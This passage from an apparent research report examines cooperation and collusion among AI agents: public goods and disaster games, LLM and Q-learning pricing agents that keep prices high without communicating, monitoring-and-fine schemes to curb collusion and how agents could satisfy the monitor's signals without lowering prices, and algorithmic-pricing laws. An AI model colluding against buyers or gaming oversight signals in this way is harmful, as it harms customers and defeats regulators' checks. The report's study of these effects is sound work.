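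Other work gives mixed results on penalties. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a simulated market of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than costly sanctions. They also cite a study in which costly punishment helped agents built on one model to keep cooperating.

When agents decide for themselves whom to punish, they often choose badly. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), groups of small models played a public goods game in which they could punish each other. The option to punish raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the models' contributions by up to 2.3 tokens. In several of the models, the agents that contributed more were punished more. If this is common, banning punishment among AI agents would reduce cooperation much less than a similar ban among people, though larger models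 may choose their targets better.

### Less harm or more cooperation?

Fewer crimes don't necessarily mean more cooperation. In the first town study, one of the three fully blocked runs had no crimes, but only three of the ten agents survived. The other seven ran out of energy, which blocking did not prevent. Agents in that study often died while still holding credits they could have used to recharge.

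Before the second study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues added energy warnings and an automatic recharge for agents with credits, and in that study all five runs with crimes blocked counted as stable. To count as stable, a town had to keep at least five agents alive, pass at least one vote on the last day and stay within its limits on crime. The crime limit favors blocking by definition, and a single successful vote is weak evidence of how well the agents worked together. The results don't show whether agents shared more or helped each other more when they couldn't commit crimes. The studies also didn't measure whether agents misled one another or joined forces against a third, which they could still do.

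Tewolde and colleagues' payoffs are better evidence of cooperation, because they rise only when agents do something that benefits the others. Blocking harmful actions is the right tool when the main problem is that agents destroy value, as in a town where punching and arson are common. To get agents to create value together, a designer also has to make contributing worthwhile, and a ban on harmful actions may have no effect on that.

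### Do agents adapt to one another?

Most of the theory in earlier sections assumes that when one agent loses an option, the others notice and change their behavior. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models do this. In the game, six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds. Every round, a player chooses whether to give nothing, 2 units or 4 units to a common pool. Unless the group has given at least 120 units by the end, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining units with a known probability. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player.

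On average, the group does best by contributing nothing when the probability of disaster is below 1/2, and exactly 120 when it is above 1/2. Yet four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk, and four of the five contributed even when there was no risk. When asked separately, several correctly identified the choice with the higher payoff, but they didn't act on it.

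The models did respond to their partners, but not in the way that would earn them the most. Huynh and colleagues paired each model with five programs that always contributed nothing, or with five that always contributed 4. In both cases the model earns the most by contributing nothing, because the pool can't reach the target in the first and reaches it without the model's contribution in the second.

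| Model | Units contributed with copies of itself | With five partners who give nothing | With five partners who always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

The first three models gave less in both cases and almost stopped once their contributions could no longer affect the outcome. Some of their earlier contributions were reasonable because they didn't know their partners were following fixed rules. Qwen and Grok kept contributing long after the outcome was settled, which no belief about their partners could justify.

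An agent bound to be generous may get a different response from each model it meets. GPT-5.6 Luna let generous partners carry most of the burden, as a selfish player would, while Grok hardly reacted. The models could learn these partners' rules only from their behavior, but models can respond immediately when a prompt states what the other side will do, as the crashes in Cobben and colleagues' Chicken games showed.

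Poor adaptation also makes groups fragile. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, with each contributing exactly 2 per round. When a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and no agent had contributed extra. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which contributed slightly more than they needed to, coped with the same replacement. A rule that requires each agent to contribute exactly its share has the same weakness if even one agent isn't bound by it.

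Users also adapt, by switching to whichever agent earns more. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated this with 512 users. Three models wrote strategies as computer code, some with instructions to be selfish and some with instructions to serve the group. Users then copied the model and instruction of others who earned more. The table shows the resulting welfare on a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best:

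| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Sharing a renewable resource | 91% | 15% |

Some small groups consist entirely of cooperative agents, and these groups earn enough that others copy them. Groups of 64 are rarely all cooperative, so selfish instructions take over. Willis and colleagues conclude that large groups need reputations, communication or limits on what agents can do, though they did not test these.

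Selection had the opposite effect in Tewolde and colleagues' simulations, raising cooperation to nearly 100% under contracts, mediators and repeated play with one partner. But their games had only two or three players, and a contract that needs everyone's consent is much harder to reach in a large group. If each agent accepts a good contract 95% of the time, independently of the rest, three agents will all accept it 86% of the time, but 64 agents will all accept it less than 4% of the time. A large group would need a contract that takes effect without unanimous consent, or a rule that binds agents whether they accept it or not.

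## When is cooperation among agents bad for everyone else?

So far, this report has mostly considered the players' own payoffs. When sellers cooperate to keep prices high, their customers lose, and can lose more than the sellers gain.

Suppose two sellers with no costs each bring 3 or 4 units to market, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units. The buyers' gain is what the units are worth to them minus what they pay.

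| Units brought to market | Price | First seller earns | Second seller earns | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 4 and 3 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 24.5 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, since bringing 4 units pays each of them more whatever the other does. If they meet repeatedly and their discount factor is at least (20 − 18)/(20 − 16), or 1/2, the threat of going back to 4 units can keep both at 3. This cartel is a cooperative equilibrium for its members. Together they earn 4 more per round than when they compete, while buyers lose 14. The difference of 10 goes to no one, because buyers go without two units that they valued at 10 and that cost nothing to supply.

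A safety constraint can have the same effect. If a developer caps each agent at 3 units, perhaps to avoid overloading a delivery network, both sellers earn 18 even if they meet only once. A price ceiling can also help sellers collude by giving them a focal point.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Sellers' pricing software can learn to collude without being told to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs started with no information about the market and couldn't communicate. With two sellers, profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

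To test whether high prices simply meant that the programs had learned badly, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, and both gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs that had no memory of past prices, and so couldn't punish cuts, earned only modestly more than the competitive profit.

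These programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which made them an unlikely threat in a real market. Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, giving them a record of recent prices and telling them to maximize long-run profit. Prices rose well above the competitive level. They rose most when the prompt also told agents not to "undermine profitability", and less when it mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

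The agents charged high prices partly to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues restarted the simulations from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent charged more. A 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

Collusion between language models is easier to disrupt when the sellers differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model:

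| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One large model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in model size didn't help buyers, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's price. Unequal data protected buyers much less when the agents used a more capable model. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 57% above the competitive level, and still charged 42% above it when one had less data.

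### A written ban and a monitored one

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of preventing collusion. In its experiment, AI agents ran two firms that repeatedly chose how much to make of two products, up to 100 units in total per round. Each firm could make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product differed between the firms. The agents saw up to 30 past rounds and kept notes, but could not message each other. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against each of the others. This made six pairings, each with 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90 per condition.

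In the first condition, the agents had no rules. In the second, the prompt prohibited colluding, restricting output, and dividing the market by specializing in different products. It also warned that the firms might be monitored, but nothing happened to a firm that disobeyed.

The third condition added enforcement. Each round, a program checked whether firms were changing output in step or producing suspiciously similar amounts, whether one firm dominated a product, and whether firms were concentrating on one product. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and could then suspend it from the market. Firms could regain good standing by diversifying. Every round, each agent read its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

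Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score combines two measures, each compared with its level in the single-round Nash equilibrium. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which is 0.5 when two firms split a product equally and 1 when one firm sells all of it. Specialization is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products. A run counted as severe if, for example, specialization was more than 2.5 times its equilibrium level.

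| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Score of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average combined profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Monitoring lowered the average score in all six configurations. The written ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the Grok pair's score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised the GPT-5 Mini pair's score from 2.93 to 3.60.

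The penalties were large enough to deter a selfish firm. If both firms made only their cheaper product and charged the monopoly price, each would earn 1,800 per round, compared with 1,444 in equilibrium. The smallest fine would take 630 of the 1,800, so dividing the market would earn a firm less than competing if it expected a fine in more than 56% of rounds. The agents had to learn this from experience. The program issued 427 fines and took action at least once in 81 of the 90 runs.

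Written warnings helped more in other experiments. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), a warning about monitoring reduced DeepSeek-V3.1 agents' prices from 57% to 24% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, two patient agents charged 29% less than the competitive price, barely above cost.

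Perhaps a ban is easier to follow when agents set prices, since they can comply by charging less. In the quantity game, firms were prompted both to maximize profit and not to specialize, even though each had one product that was cheaper to make. Keppo and colleagues also point out that sellers may have no incentive to add such an instruction, and that regulators would struggle to verify it.

### What the collusion score misses

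The score measures how firms divide the market, which is only loosely related to what buyers pay. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based their market on an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which each product's price is 100 minus half its total output. With that formula and the production costs above, four possible outcomes are:

| Each firm's output of its cheaper and its other product | Price | Profit per firm | Score |
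|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (Nash equilibrium) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 | 70 | 1,800 | 4 |
| 30 and 30 | 70 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |

Buyers pay 70 in both the second and third rows, but only the second counts as collusion. In the third row, the firms restrict output just as much but split both products equally. In the last row, the score is the worst possible, yet buyers pay less than in equilibrium. This case is plausible, since Lin and colleagues' agents often settled on allocations of roughly 80 and 5.

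The enforcement program might catch the third case, because it also looks for firms whose outputs stay too similar. But two of its four signals are the same measures that make up the score, so a firm that learned to avoid fines by diversifying would improve its score whether or not prices fell. The lower profits under monitoring don't show that prices fell either, because the fines account for some of the drop. The main results don't include the prices buyers paid.

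The experiment also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, which told agents every round what they were doing wrong and how to fix it. A fourth condition with notices but no fines would have helped separate the two. The experiment is strong evidence that monitored rules change what these agents do, but weaker evidence that the rules protect buyers.

### Restrictions aimed at collusion

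A cartel needs its members to notice a defection and punish it soon enough. Rules can therefore slow retaliation, restrict the data that makes it possible, or reduce the profit from high prices.

In the example with two sellers, suppose the daily discount factor is 0.9. If a seller can respond to a rival's extra unit the next day, the cartel is stable, because 0.9 is more than 1/2. If sellers can change their offers only once a week, all at the same time, a defector keeps the extra profit for seven days. The weekly discount factor is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so the cartel fails because this is less than 1/2.

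But a limit on how often prices change can backfire if sellers take turns changing them. Calvano and colleagues cite theory and experiments suggesting that sellers coordinate more easily when each commits to a price for a while. Such a limit would also delay price cuts that benefit buyers.

Another option is to prevent pricing software from using rivals' past prices, which would make it more like the programs without memory that Calvano and colleagues studied. This might not always be enough, because Calvano and colleagues cite work showing that pricing systems that ignore competitors can overcharge by mistake when they underestimate how many customers a higher price will drive away.

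Garra tested two measures that don't depend on the agents' cooperation. One subtracted expected damages from a seller's profit when prices stayed above the competitive level. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the formula, and prices ended up only 8% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The other measure added a third seller that picked random prices around the competitive level for two sellers, which pushed the original sellers' prices below the competitive level for three. Garra ran only seven simulations per prompt and condition. A regulator also can't easily create a new competitor, and calculating the damages requires knowing what the competitive price would have been.

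### Laws and settlements

Recent American rules focus on shared software and data, largely because of RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to Keppo and colleagues, a federal settlement with RealPage targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic information. Renters also sued RealPage and many landlords, alleging that they conspired to inflate rents. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists a fund of $359.9 million and says that the settling defendants agreed to change their practices but deny wrongdoing. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court has approved the deal. The parties settled without a ruling on who was right, so the size of the fund doesn't show how much the software raised rents.

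New York has banned landlords from using certain pricing algorithms since December 15, 2025, and RealPage has sued to challenge the law (Bloomberg Government, *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law*, 2025). The ban also covers outside companies that perform a "coordinating function" for separate landlords (JD Supra, *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting*). But a landlord may use AI software that draws on data from its own properties if the data isn't shared (HSF Kramer, *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect*, 2025).

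California's law, in force since January 1, 2026, applies beyond housing. Squire Patton Boggs' *State Legislation Increasingly Targets Pricing Technologies* says the law forbids using or distributing pricing technology as part of an agreement in restraint of trade, and makes it a separate offense to coerce another firm into adopting such technology. Arnold & Porter's *Algorithmic Pricing Bans Go Coast to Coast* (2025) lists eight cities that have prohibited algorithmic rent setting, but Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill.

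Keppo and colleagues' results with unequal data support the theory behind these rules, but the small effect on GPT-5-mini is a reason not to rely on data limits alone. They also cite field evidence from German gas stations, where pricing algorithms raised margins only when all the local competitors used them. Fish and colleagues' experiments present a harder case, in which each seller runs its own agent and nobody shares private data or agrees to anything. Calvano and colleagues warned in 2020 that antitrust policy would miss this kind of collusion because it typically targets explicit agreements.

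### Separating cartels from useful cooperation

Suppose two delivery companies' agents divide a city so that one company serves the north and the other the south. This could save fuel and lower prices, or it could let each company overcharge customers in its half. Idowu and colleagues, cited by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, call the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation the "boundary problem".

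One approach is to judge cooperation by its results. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers, whatever reasoning produced them. Calvano and colleagues think high prices aren't enough to prove collusion, since they may come from poor learning, so they look for a scheme that rewards high prices and punishes price cuts. Their test is better at explaining why prices are high, but it can't identify harm by itself. Two agents that share spare computing time, and stop sharing with a partner that doesn't reciprocate, use the same kind of scheme without hurting anyone, and a general ban on retaliation would stop their sharing as well as the collusion.

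Rules about data don't require anyone to interpret behavior, but the same data can have good and bad uses. Keppo and colleagues note that rental records show both what competing landlords charge and what tenants are willing to pay. They cite research showing that restricting firms' access to consumer data can hurt consumers when firms compete, but leave open how regulators should treat data with both uses.

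Rules about instructions are even harder to write. Fish and colleagues found that an innocuous phrase in a prompt could raise prices, so a regulator couldn't simply search prompts for requests to collude. Asking the model doesn't work either. GPT-4 responded that it wouldn't help a seller collude, although agents built on it had kept prices high in their experiments. They quote a Justice Department official who says that blaming the model doesn't count as compliance, which leaves the burden on the company.

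The most direct test is whether outsiders end up worse off than they would if the agents acted separately. For the delivery companies, that means comparing prices and service in each half of the city with what customers would get if both companies served all of it. A developer can make this comparison in a simulated market, where costs and demand are known. A regulator usually has to estimate both, and the companies have an incentive to dispute the estimates.
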